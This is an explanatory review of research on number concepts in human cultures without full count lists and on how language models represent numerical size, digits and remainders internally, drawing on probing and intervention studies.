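Low-counters began the task two pebbles below their own highest count, but this didn't build the result into the design, because anyone who could match exactly without words would have passed that count after three correct answers. General indifference to number can't easily explain the result either, because it wouldn't make each person stop matching accurately near their own last number word. Schooling and trade are harder to rule out, because people with more experience of either are likely to count higher and may also have learned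 other ways of keeping track.

The experiment also raises a problem for the idea that exact equality needs no support. When the rows were parallel and had more than five pebbles, low-counters were right only 70% of the time. They knew at least six number words, yet they did worse than the Pirahã in Frank's study, who knew none. Differences in the materials and the amount of training could explain this. Whatever the reason, people seem to vary in how well they can pair objects one for one, and they don't all do it spontaneously.

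Deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without access to a sign language are in almost the reverse situation to the Pirahã. They live among people who count and use money, but they communicate with gestures they invented, called homesigns, which include no count list. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested four of them. They held up fingers to communicate about quantities, but above three they didn't consistently hold up the right number. They also made mistakes when matching sets of more than three objects. Living in an economy that uses exact numbers was not enough to give them exact number concepts. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) cite the homesigners as evidence that even keeping track on the fingers is not universal.

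The main evidence on the other side comes from Australia. *Numerical thought with and without words* (Butterworth and colleagues, 2008) compared children aged four to seven who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, two languages with very few number words, with English-speaking indigenous children in Melbourne. The tasks avoided number words. In one, the experimenter tapped two sticks together and the child put out a counter for each tap. The groups did equally well, and Butterworth and colleagues concluded that the children had the same number concepts. However, some of the children seem to have remembered sets by reproducing the positions of the counters, which is another way to keep track of an exact quantity without words. The groups could also have tied because both were partly estimating, since many English-speaking four-year-olds are only just learning what counting is for.

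### Schooling and trade

Tsimane' children learn the meanings of number words in the same order as American children. They start with "one", then add "two", "three" and sometimes "four", and then grasp how counting works for all the words they know. But they take up to three or four times as long. Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, tested 100 of them, aged 4 to 11, to find out why. The children memorised the list of number words later than American children do, and then still took time to learn to hand over the right number of tokens on request. Shyness wasn't the main reason for the delay. Performance was closely related to schooling. Only 4% of the children spoke Spanish well, but 59% were better at reciting numbers in Spanish than in Tsimane', probably because they had learned the Spanish numbers at school.

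In *Diverse mathematical knowledge among indigenous Amazonians*, O'Shaughnessy, Cruz Cordero and colleagues pooled data on more than 800 Tsimane' children and found no full counters among those who had never been to school. Yet more than half of unschooled Tsimane' adults can count, which da Silva Sinha and colleagues suggest may be due to buying and selling. People seem to be able to learn a count list through school or through trade. Either could also improve performance on matching tasks directly, by giving people practice in noticing a difference of one item.

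### The Awetý, who count to twenty

The Awetý are a community of about 365 people in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues, whose team includes a native speaker of the language, found that all the participants counted to 20 without hesitation and said it was impossible to go further in Awetý. According to the only earlier published description, the language had five or ten numerals, and those above five were unstable.

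Twelve Awetý speakers and twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese then took a series of tests on the numbers from 1 to 20. When blocks lay in a line and stayed in view, the Awetý reproduced the number correctly on about 97% of trials and the Portuguese speakers on 98–99%. The largest gap was in a task in which people listened to a recording of knocks and then put out a block for each one. With the numbers in random order, the Awetý averaged 87.5% and the Portuguese speakers 93.2%. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the samples were too small to establish that the groups are equal.

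The Awetý did far better on these tasks than the Pirahã or the Mundurukú did on theirs, as the tool account predicts for people with a count list that reaches 20. Other explanations are possible. All the Awetý participants spoke at least one other language, and some knew the numerals of Kamaiurá, which also reach 20, or of Portuguese, which have no limit. Some had been to local schools that teach basic arithmetic. The participants also used their fingers and toes throughout, so it's unclear how much the number words helped. A test with 25 or 30 blocks would have been more informative, because the Tsimane' results imply that Awetý speakers should start estimating at those quantities unless they switch to another language.

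### Is exact number innate?

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe two specific mechanisms that nativists have proposed. Gallistel and Gelman suggested in 1992 that an inborn accumulator, like a cup that receives one scoop for each item, underlies both rough and exact number. Leslie, Gelman and Gallistel suggested in 2008 that infants have an innate concept of one and an innate successor function, S(x) = x + 1. Applying the function once to one gives two, and applying it six times gives seven. On this view, a child who learns the word "seven" attaches it to a concept the child's mind could already produce.

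O'Shaughnessy and colleagues object that an innate system should appear in every society, at roughly the same age and without much difficulty, as puberty does, and that exact number does not. Some languages lack words for exact numbers. Children who can already recite the count list need a year or more to learn what the words mean, although they typically learn other words from about ten examples. The delay among the Tsimane' is comparable to an entire society reaching puberty at around 40.

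A nativist can answer part of this, because people have concepts for which they have no words, and children may be slow to attach words to concepts they already have. It is harder for a nativist to explain why Pirahã and Mundurukú adults failed tasks that required no number words. A nativist might say that these adults had the concept but couldn't keep it in mind, like the Americans who couldn't count because their verbal memory was busy. But then the innate concept of seven would be almost useless until someone supplied a tool for keeping it in mind. Having a concept requires being able to sort cases by it, so someone who can't distinguish seven spools from eight once they are out of sight doesn't yet have the concept "exactly seven".

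Exact equality is more plausibly innate. In *One-to-one correspondence without language*, Koopman, Arre and colleagues (2019) had three baboons choose between two containers of food with nearly equal amounts, such as four pieces and five. When the experimenter filled one container and then the other, the baboons chose the larger amount 56.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the experimenter added pieces to both containers together and then an extra piece to one, they chose correctly 66.9% of the time. The baboons apparently noticed that the containers matched until the extra piece was added. They didn't need to know how many pieces there were, so this is evidence for only one component of counting, and their grasp of it was fragile.

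Separating exact equality from particular numbers reduces the conflict between the four accounts. Animals and people without number words show some grasp of exact equality, which counts against the claim that words create the whole idea of exactness. Representing particular numbers above about four seems to require a count list or a substitute such as fingers. Pitt and colleagues say language enables large exact number concepts, whereas Frank and colleagues say words don't change the underlying representations. But Pitt's team is mainly concerned with holding a particular number in mind, and Frank's with recognising that two sets match.

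Economic need explains some of the variation in who develops these tools, but not all of it. In Mesopotamia, people tracked goods with clay tokens for millennia before they began pressing number signs into tablets in about 3400 BCE. For centuries, the value of a sign depended on what was being recorded, so the same round mark could mean ten sheep, six lots of barley or eighteen lots of field area. Scribes developed a system of pure numbers, the same for sheep and barley, only towards the end of the third millennium BCE. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues take this as evidence that administrators' needs drove the development of abstract number. But the Pirahã have rejected numbers as outsiders' knowledge, even though they would probably benefit from them when they trade. The people of Ponam Island, off New Guinea, had numerals beyond 9,000 but as a rule didn't count people, and many parents of large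 families had to stop and think before saying how many children they had.

### Bases, bodies and improvisation

A numeral system builds large numbers out of small ones, so its users don't have to learn a new word for every number. Its base is the number around which it repeats. Linguists who use the term strictly require the pattern *xn + y*, where *n* is the base. In English *n* is ten, so 25 is 2 × 10 + 5. Other systems use five or twenty, or more rarely three, four or six.

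Many numeral systems mix bases. A common pattern in Papua New Guinea and Oceania combines two, five and twenty, so that nine is 5 + 2 + 2. Yoruba, a West African language, relies mainly on twenty and also uses subtraction, so 45 is three twenties, less ten, less five. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues think such systems pose a problem for the theory of an innate successor function, which should make repeatedly adding one the most natural way to build numerals. The argument isn't very strong, because people might choose a shorter expression for a number however they conceive of it.

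Other counting systems use positions on the body. The Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea traditionally used 27, running from one hand up over the head and down to the other. Older Oksapmin people correctly added eight objects to six when they could see them all, by touching each object in turn and moving along the body. They found the same sum hard when the objects were out of sight. Younger people who took more part in the cash economy had invented ways to do it, for instance by treating the name of a body part as a number instead of a place. So having a count list doesn't automatically enable someone to calculate in their head.

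The Kewa, also of Papua New Guinea, have a base-four system of number words and a separate system of counting on body parts, which they use for things like the calendar. Informants couldn't say which body part corresponded to a given number word. Since both systems put items in a fixed order, an outsider could easily write a conversion table. Two sets of concepts can therefore be translatable in principle even if no one who uses them has ever translated between them.

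Some number expressions hardly form a system. For *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025), Zariquiey, Núñez and colleagues interviewed fifteen speakers of seven closely related languages from the western Amazon. The languages have settled words for "one" and "two", though even these are closer to "single" and "pair", and the word for "one" can also mean "a few". Speakers improvise expressions for higher numbers. They accepted eight different forms for "seven", most of them variations on "hand and pair". For "eight", Mastanawa speakers gave both "pair and pair and pair and pair" and an expression built from hands. In Hunikuin, "six" can be "one hand and a head", and "seven" can be "one hand and the back of a head". When three Hunikuin speakers said "three", one held up four fingers, another held up two, and the other held up three.

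Zariquiey and colleagues conclude that these expressions have no true base and aren't numerals in the full sense, because they don't belong to a shared counting sequence. Speakers also rarely use them. In the researchers' recordings of people explaining how to prepare food and medicine, speakers always gave the quantities in Spanish. A published dictionary of one of the languages, Sharanawa, lists numerals up to twenty, but such a list shows only what speakers can produce when a linguist asks.

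### What doesn't vary

Shipibo-Konibo belongs to the same language family but has a complete decimal system. Its speakers took almost all the numerals above two from Quechua, an Andean language, probably in colonial times. Such borrowing is common. The Tsimane' use Spanish words for numbers above 100. Greek astronomers adopted Babylonian base-sixty notation, which they combined with their own alphabetic numerals. People could hardly have mixed numerals in this way if the new ones had implied different arithmetic from the old.

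Languages can build their number words on different bases, but sums have the same answers in all of them because of how counting works. To count is to pair each item with one word from a list in a fixed order and report the last word. If you count seven marbles and then five more, you will stop at the twelfth word on the list, whether you count in English or Yoruba. The order in which you pick up the marbles makes no difference, so 5 + 7 has to equal 7 + 5. The base does affect how long the words are and which sums are easy.

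The direct evidence for this agreement is limited but consistent. Awetý speakers saw pictures of fruit in a basket and fruit that had fallen out, then pointed to the picture that showed how many were left. They chose correctly 96.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% for Portuguese speakers and about 33% expected from guessing. When Awetý speakers used their own number words to answer a similar question about fish in a trap, they were right 92.2% of the time. Their wrong answers were rarely off by more than one, so the mistakes seem to come from losing track rather than from a different idea of subtraction.

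People who can count can also discover consequences of counting that nobody has taught them. Language Log's *The cognitive technology of number* describes a five-year-old who announced that there are "fair numbers", which you can share equally with a friend, and "unfair numbers", which you can't. The child had found even and odd numbers without having the words for them. But children can count correctly before they understand that every number has a successor or that the numbers never end. It isn't known whether the Awetý, whose own count stops at twenty, think the numbers stop there.

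This agreement is partly a matter of definition. If someone insisted that seven marbles and five marbles make thirteen, and no recount changed their mind, we would doubt that they meant seven by "seven". But the definition doesn't guarantee that people in different societies will acquire concepts that meet it. People who learn a full count list generally do. Cultures differ much more in which number concepts they have. Many have had no concept of "exactly seven", and European mathematicians long resisted negative numbers, although Mesopotamian accountants had recorded debts thousands of years earlier.

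## How language models represent size

A model trained only on text learns about quantity from how numerals and number words occur in sentences, so it could in principle treat "30" as just another word. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for something like the mental number line, and tested whether larger numbers are closer together on it, as they seem to be in people.

### Looking for a number line

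To study how a model represents size, researchers usually put many numbers into the same sentence, such as "The number 40 is a quantity", and record the model's activations for each. They average each number's activations over several sentences to remove most of the effect of any particular wording. They then measure the distance between each pair of averaged vectors and compare the distances with two predictions. If the numbers lie on an evenly spaced line, 10 and 100 should be ten times as far apart as 1 and 10, whereas on a logarithmic line the two distances should be the same.

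The last step is a causal intervention, because a good fit doesn't show that the model uses this arrangement. The researchers shift a number's activation towards those of larger numbers and check whether the model answers as if the number were larger.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six models prompts such as "12=12, 995=995, 7=7, 103=" and recorded the activation at the final equals sign, where the model is about to repeat the last number. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these activations varied most. This method does not use any information about which number produced which activation, so the numbers will fall in order along that direction only if size, or something correlated with it, accounts for much of the variation.

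AlQuabeh and colleagues measured the spacing by comparing successive tenfold steps, such as 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. Their measure, β, is the typical ratio of one step's length to that of the step before it. It is 10 on an evenly spaced line, 1 on a logarithmic line, and below 1 on a line that is even more compressed. They repeated the experiment with random strings of letters to see whether longer strings would form a line of their own. In the table, order is a rank correlation, so 1 means perfect order and 0 means none.

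| Model | β for numbers | Order of numbers | Order of letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

All six values of β are much closer to 1 than to 10. But in Llama-3.1-8B the numbers are hardly in order, so its β means little. In Pythia and Mistral the letter strings are almost as well ordered as the numbers, which suggests that length alone could produce much of the line. Numbers still formed a stronger line than letters. The main direction accounted for 31–60% of the variation among number activations, compared with 16–24% among letter activations.

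The result also depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a method that takes the true numbers into account, β rose in every model, to between 1.15 and 14.87. Such a method finds the direction that best predicts the values it is given, which is not necessarily the direction along which the activations vary most.

### Two meanings of "linear"

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave three models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear probes to read the numbers from the models' activations. The probes' readings correlated strongly with the true values from the first layer onwards, and more complicated probes did no better.

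Because the numbers covered such a wide range, Zhu and colleagues trained the probes to predict each number's logarithm (to base 2) rather than the number itself. On that scale 8, 16 and 32 become 3, 4 and 5. If a probe succeeds, its predictions rely on a direction along which doublings are evenly spaced, as they are on a logarithmic number line. "Linearly" in the title describes how the probe calculates its prediction, so it doesn't imply that the model spaces numbers evenly.

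The probes recovered only rough size. Fewer than half of their readings were within 1% of the true number, which is far too imprecise for adding ten-digit numbers. But when Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in six middle layers of Mistral-7B along the direction the probes had found, the model gave a larger answer to 73% of four-digit additions. In one case, its answer to 2,936 + 3,519 rose from 6,455 to 12,515. They counted any larger answer as a success, so this shows that the direction affects the model's sums, but not that a given push changes the answer by a predictable amount.

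In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (March 2026), Cacioli tried to reconcile the two sets of findings. Cacioli argued that a linear probe can succeed on a logarithmic line because the compression is smooth, so any short stretch of the line is nearly even. This is a sound point about probes in general, but Cacioli says Zhu and colleagues found that a linear target worked best. Their target was actually logarithmic, so the two sets of findings hardly conflict.

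Cacioli's own measurements are better evidence for compression than either earlier study. Cacioli registered the hypotheses in advance and tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, on durations from a second to a year, and on distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Logarithmic spacing fit better than even spacing in all 96 combinations of the two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 upper layers of each model. In Llama's best layers for numbers, logarithmic spacing accounted for 83–88% of the variation in distances between number vectors, compared with 14–32% for even spacing.

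Larger numbers also have more digits, so a model could produce a similar pattern by grouping numerals by length. Cacioli estimated that size accounted for 55–63% of the variation and the number of digits for 8–15%. But the curve may not be exactly logarithmic. For durations, a power law, which is also a compressed curve, fitted better in 9 of Llama's 16 layers, and Cacioli acknowledges that the method can't distinguish between smooth compressed curves in general.

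### Does the number line guide the answers?

If a model compares quantities by their positions on a noisy logarithmic line, its answers should obey Weber's law. Cacioli tested this with questions that mixed formats, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, so that the models couldn't just compare digits. Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, within the range Cacioli gives for people (0.10–0.25). Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. But Mistral also scored only 50% when comparing ordinary numerals, because it chose according to which option came first, so the question format may explain its poor results.

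Llama was therefore the only one of the two planned models in the human range. Cacioli later added a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, as an exploratory check, and it had a Weber fraction of 0.18. But the confidence intervals are wide, from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

Llama also resembles people less than you would think from the single figure. It was right 75% of the time when one number was 5% larger than the other, and 89% of the time when one was three times as large. By the error formula for the approximate number system, a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would score about 57% on the first comparison and over 99% on the second. Llama did better than such a person on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones, so its mistakes probably come mostly from something other than a noisy sense of size, such as trouble converting "three dozen" into a number.

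Both models performed at chance (47–50%) when comparing durations and distances, even though their vectors for these quantities also had logarithmic geometry. Cacioli takes this as evidence that geometry doesn't guarantee competence. But the questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, and the models' activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not especially alike, so the models may have failed to convert units rather than to compare durations. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in a single unit if this problem arose, but didn't. The mixed units also make the geometry harder to interpret, since phrases in seconds, minutes and hours could fall roughly in order of size just because of their units.

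To test for a causal role, Cacioli pushed Llama's activations along the direction of increasing size as it compared numbers, and measured the effect against that of pushes in ten random directions. In layer 5, where the logarithmic geometry is still fairly weak, the push along the size direction changed the model's answer probabilities 4.1 times as much as a random push, although the average change was only 2.8 percentage points. In layer 23, where the geometry is strongest, the ratio was 1.2, so the size direction there had almost no specific influence on the comparison.

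The later layers may still use size in a way that a push in one straight direction doesn't disturb. Cacioli also derived the direction from only 26 numbers, while each vector has 4,096 entries, so many different directions would have fitted equally well. But Zhu and colleagues, using a different method, also found information about size in many places where the model seemed to make little use of it. They could read the first number in an addition problem from the activations at every later word, yet changing the activations at most of those words had almost no effect on the model's answer.

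A model can also have the information it needs and still get the answer wrong. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven fairly small models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Linear probes picked the larger number from the activations 93.5–98.9% of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time. The models made no mistakes when both numerals were in the same notation.

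Comparing the models with the probes favours the probes, which were trained on the task, while the models saw only one example. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the task too, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. It rose to 95% when the training also rewarded activations from which a probe could read the result of the numerical comparison. So before this training, the models seem to have lacked a reliable way to use the information to answer.

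### Similar numbers and similar digits

The similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected from models reflect both the size of numbers and how they are written. To find out whether this mixture leads to bad decisions, they gave the models problems like choosing between two test tubes, with concentrations of 231 and 357 parts per million, when about 331 is needed. The better choice is 357, because it is off by 26 and 231 is off by 100. But 231 looks more like 331, because it differs in only one digit and 357 differs in two.

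GPT-4o chose the tube with the similar digits in only 0.02% of such problems. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 11% and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 37%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 0.4%, 19% and 47%. Marjieh and colleagues chose numbers for which the two kinds of similarity favored different answers, so these rates overstate how often the models would make this mistake in ordinary use. Still, a person who understood the question would hardly ever pick 231.

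Spelling matters more when the notation is unfamiliar. In base 4, the numerals 333 and 1000 stand for 63 and 64, so neighbouring numbers can be written with entirely different digits. When Marjieh and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B that the numerals were in base 4, the share of variation in its ratings that size alone could explain fell from 78% to 34%, while the share that spelling alone could explain rose from 11% to 37%. For GPT-4o, the share for size fell from 43% to 30% and the share for spelling rose from 36% to 43%. In base 8, spelling also became more important relative to size for both models. People who rarely see base 4 might also be misled by the digits, but the study had no human comparison group.

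Context can weaken the effect of spelling without removing it. Across all six models in ordinary base 10, spelling alone explained about 21% of the variation in ratings. This fell to 16% when the prompt labelled the numerals as integers and rose to 31% when it labelled them as strings of characters. Inside Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained to read numerical distance gave readings that correlated at 0.92 with the true distance but also at 0.39 with the difference in spelling. (The two true measures correlate with each other at 0.27, so only part of that 0.39 is contamination.)

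The way we write numbers also leaves gaps in the models' number lines. In a follow-up study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), six models had wider gaps between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100 than a logarithmic line predicts. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average of the other steps. Cacioli found no extra gap at 15 and very little at 150, where the number of digits stays the same, and none at the border between cold and hot temperatures. Most of the models split 10 into more tokens than 9, but Llama-3 uses one token for each and still has the gap.

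Being influenced by notation doesn't necessarily make a language model unlike people. Cacioli cites a 1981 experiment in which people comparing two-digit numerals showed jumps in response time at the boundaries between decades. Unlike language models, though, people can also judge dots and tones, where the way numerals are written is irrelevant.

### The same relations in different tasks

A number can give the size of a set, as in "I have a total of 3 apples", or a place in a sequence, as in "The number after two is three". Hu and colleagues tested whether the vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 keep the same arrangement across such uses. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the vectors from one task to fit those from another as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.01, compared with between 0.08 and 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers first.

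The relations between numbers were much the same in each task, even though the vectors mostly lay in separate parts of the space. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The figure was only 36–42% even for the closely related tasks of finding the next and previous numbers. Digits and number words also lay in different regions but had similar arrangements. Sentences about odd and even numbers or about primes didn't follow the common pattern, and Hu and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

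A probe trained on one use of numbers may therefore fail on another. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation, and it accounted for over 99% of the variation in size. A probe they trained only on decimals accounted for 56% when they tested it on scientific notation.

Most of these studies used short sentences written for the experiments, and the results are less clear for ordinary text. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) took numbers from web pages and sorted them by order of magnitude, from single digits to hundreds of millions. Probes partly recovered the numbers' size, accounting for 54–69% of its variation in the best layers of three models. But the average activations for the different magnitudes spread over four or five dimensions and were not clearly ordered along any line.

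Bassi and Tomar's result makes it unsafe to assume that a model uses one number line for all numbers. Numbers on web pages can be years, prices, scores or parts of addresses, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models may represent these roles in different subspaces. That would fit Hu and colleagues' results with tidier sentences. But Hu and colleagues still found the numbers 1 to 9 roughly in order when they took them from Wikipedia, so the range of sizes may matter as well as the variety of uses.

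### How a model tracks the length of a line

A model may also have to track a quantity that the text never states. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, where a new line begins when the next word would cross the limit. (Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.) People can see when they are running out of room, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths.

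In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The word "tin" would bring it to 46, so it fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. To get this right, the model has to count the characters so far, work out the limit from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit.

The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 follow a curve that twists through six dimensions. A linear probe still accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count, much as a ruler held beside a coiled spring can measure how far along the spring a point is, even though the wire isn't straight.

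Gurnee and colleagues think the curve helps because it keeps neighbouring counts apart within a small region. On a straight line, 150 positions would either need a great length or sit so close together that noise would confuse neighbouring counts. The curve also lets the model compare two quantities by rotation. The model has a second curve for the width of the line of text, and certain attention heads, which are components that relate a token to earlier ones, rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is strongest when the line of text is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one of them could.

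The causal evidence here is stronger than in the studies of numerals. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that represents the count with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether the line would break. Erasing that part damaged its predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. They also produced a kind of visual illusion. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a new starting point, and the heads that count characters sometimes attend to them. Adding "@@" to the aluminum example shifted those heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction.

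The model's count of characters becomes less precise as it grows, as people's rough sense of quantity does. Gurnee and colleagues found ten components of the activations that each respond to a range of counts, with wider ranges for larger counts. They compare this with how animal brains represent number. Probes trained to predict the exact count were typically off by about five characters, so the model seems to have a good estimate of the length rather than an exact count.

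Bassi and Tomar found similar geometry in three open models, where one-dimensional curves represent which column of a table a token is in. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports components in open models that respond to particular positions in a line, and warns that automatically generated labels for these components often miss their role in counting.

### Which human effects appear in models

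Hu and colleagues looked for the distance, size and ratio effects that psychologists find when people compare numbers. A model uses the same layers whichever numbers it is comparing, so it has no direct equivalent of a slow response. They instead measured the similarity between the vectors for different numbers, assuming that numbers with more similar vectors are harder to tell apart. The distance and ratio effects were almost perfect in both of the models they report in detail. The size effect was steady in BERT, an early language model, but uneven in Qwen2.5-Math, where it appeared for "greater than" and the next number but not for "smaller than" or the previous number.

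The models' number lines are like people's in order and compression, but they don't match any one human result exactly. Models compress numerals, whereas educated American adults space number words evenly on a line. The models' compression is closer to that of the Mundurukú, or to the pattern in educated adults' response times. Their accuracy is less humanlike than their geometry, since Llama's depended only weakly on the ratio between numbers and Mistral's didn't follow Weber's law at all. The usual left-to-right direction of human number lines has no clear counterpart in models, because their vectors have no left or right.

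These models are all smaller or older than the current frontier models. The open models whose activations researchers examined have at most about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019. Stronger models make fewer behavioural errors. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 94% of the mixed-notation questions on which the small models scored near chance, and GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong test tube. Compression appears in models from several families, so it may well persist in larger ones, but the researchers could not look inside GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 to check.

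## How language models represent digits and remainders

A compressed number line is enough to tell that 62 is more than 37, but it's poorly suited to adding 37 and 25. The answer must be exactly 62, and the line places 61, 62 and 63 close together. Many models also represent numbers as points on circles, which keeps neighbouring numbers far apart.

### A circle for the last digit

The units wheel of a car's odometer has the digits 0 to 9 around its rim and returns to 0 after 9, so it shows only the last digit of the distance. Two entries of a model's vector can also represent the last digit of a number, because together they give a point on a circle. If adding 1 to the number turns the point by 36 degrees, adding 10 makes a full turn. Every number that ends in 7 therefore lands on the same point, at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees.

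To add two numbers on this circle, you add their angles. For 37 + 25, the angles are 252° and 180°, which add up to 432°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 72°, or 2 × 36°, so the last digit of the answer is 2. The full answer, 62, has the same angle as 2 and 92, because the angle depends only on the last digit.

A circle with a period of 100 can supply the tens digit. Each step on it is 3.6°, so 37 is at 133.2° and 25 is at 90°, and these angles add up to 223.2°, the position of 62. This circle could do the whole sum if it were precise enough. But 61 and 63 are only 3.6° away from 62, so a little noise would make the answer wrong. Neighbouring numbers are ten times as far apart on a circle with a period of 10. On a circle with a period of 2, all even numbers are at 0° and all odd numbers are at 180°. A model with several circles can therefore get a rough answer from a long period and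 correct it with short ones.

A number n on a circle with period T has the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), where 2π is a full turn. Each coordinate is a Fourier feature, a component of number vectors that repeats with a fixed period. The number's position on the circle gives its remainder after division by T. A circle with a period of 10 gives the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit, and a circle with a period of 5 gives the remainder after division by 5.

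Researchers look for these features by putting a model's vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on in order and applying a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the vectors vary at each period. A spike at period 10 means something in the vectors repeats every ten numbers.

### The helix and its causal tests

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. They proposed that a model's vector for a number a combines a straight line with four circles, whose periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100:

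helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C turns the nine entries in brackets into a vector as long as the model's own, and the researchers chose C to fit the model's activations. They call the shape a helix because, with the line and just one circle, the numbers would climb as they turned, like the steps of a spiral staircase.

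To test whether the models use this shape, they replaced activations with vectors calculated from the formula. For example, they could run a model on 12 + 25 and replace its activation for 12 with the formula's vector for 37. If the formula captures what the model uses, the model should now favour 62. They compared the result with two other replacements: the model's real activation for 37, and a simplified version that kept only the nine directions along which the activations vary most. The table shows how much each replacement raised GPT-J's score for the right answer, at the layer where that replacement worked best.

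| Task | Real activation | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix did better than the nine main directions and nearly as well as the real activation. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations themselves.

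The helix scores lower than the nine main directions on the last three tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this to mean that number vectors may contain structure beyond the helix that the model uses for these tasks. The model seems to use something the helix leaves out even for "solve x − a = 0", which only requires it to repeat a.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm, after a method that earlier researchers found in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines two angles into one. It might use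 the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), or another method with the same result. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's, so Llama may partly use another method.

GPT-J's mistakes look different from those of a pupil who adds in columns. Its wrong answers are usually exactly 10 too low (46% of cases) or 10 too high (28%). A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 also gets an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that GPT-J's errors were more common in those sums. They think the error arises at the end of the computation, because the features with a period of 10 also raise the scores of answers that are 10 away from the right one.

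"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that the circles in GPT-J's representation of numbers protect the model against noise. As a test, the paper fits a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 and adds numbers by their positions on it. The line accounts for 99.7% of the variation, but this method gets fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

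### Adding months in base ten

Models also arrange the months of the year in a circle, and the days of the week in another. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as it does in an ordinary sum, getting 14, and then converting 14 into February. It doesn't move halfway round the circle of months, although that would give the same answer.

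They showed this by moving parts of activations between prompts. When they put the part that holds the answer to "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whichever months the question mentioned. The reverse transfer, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers in this direction gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month name. At this stage the model still distinguishes 9 from 21, although both later become September.

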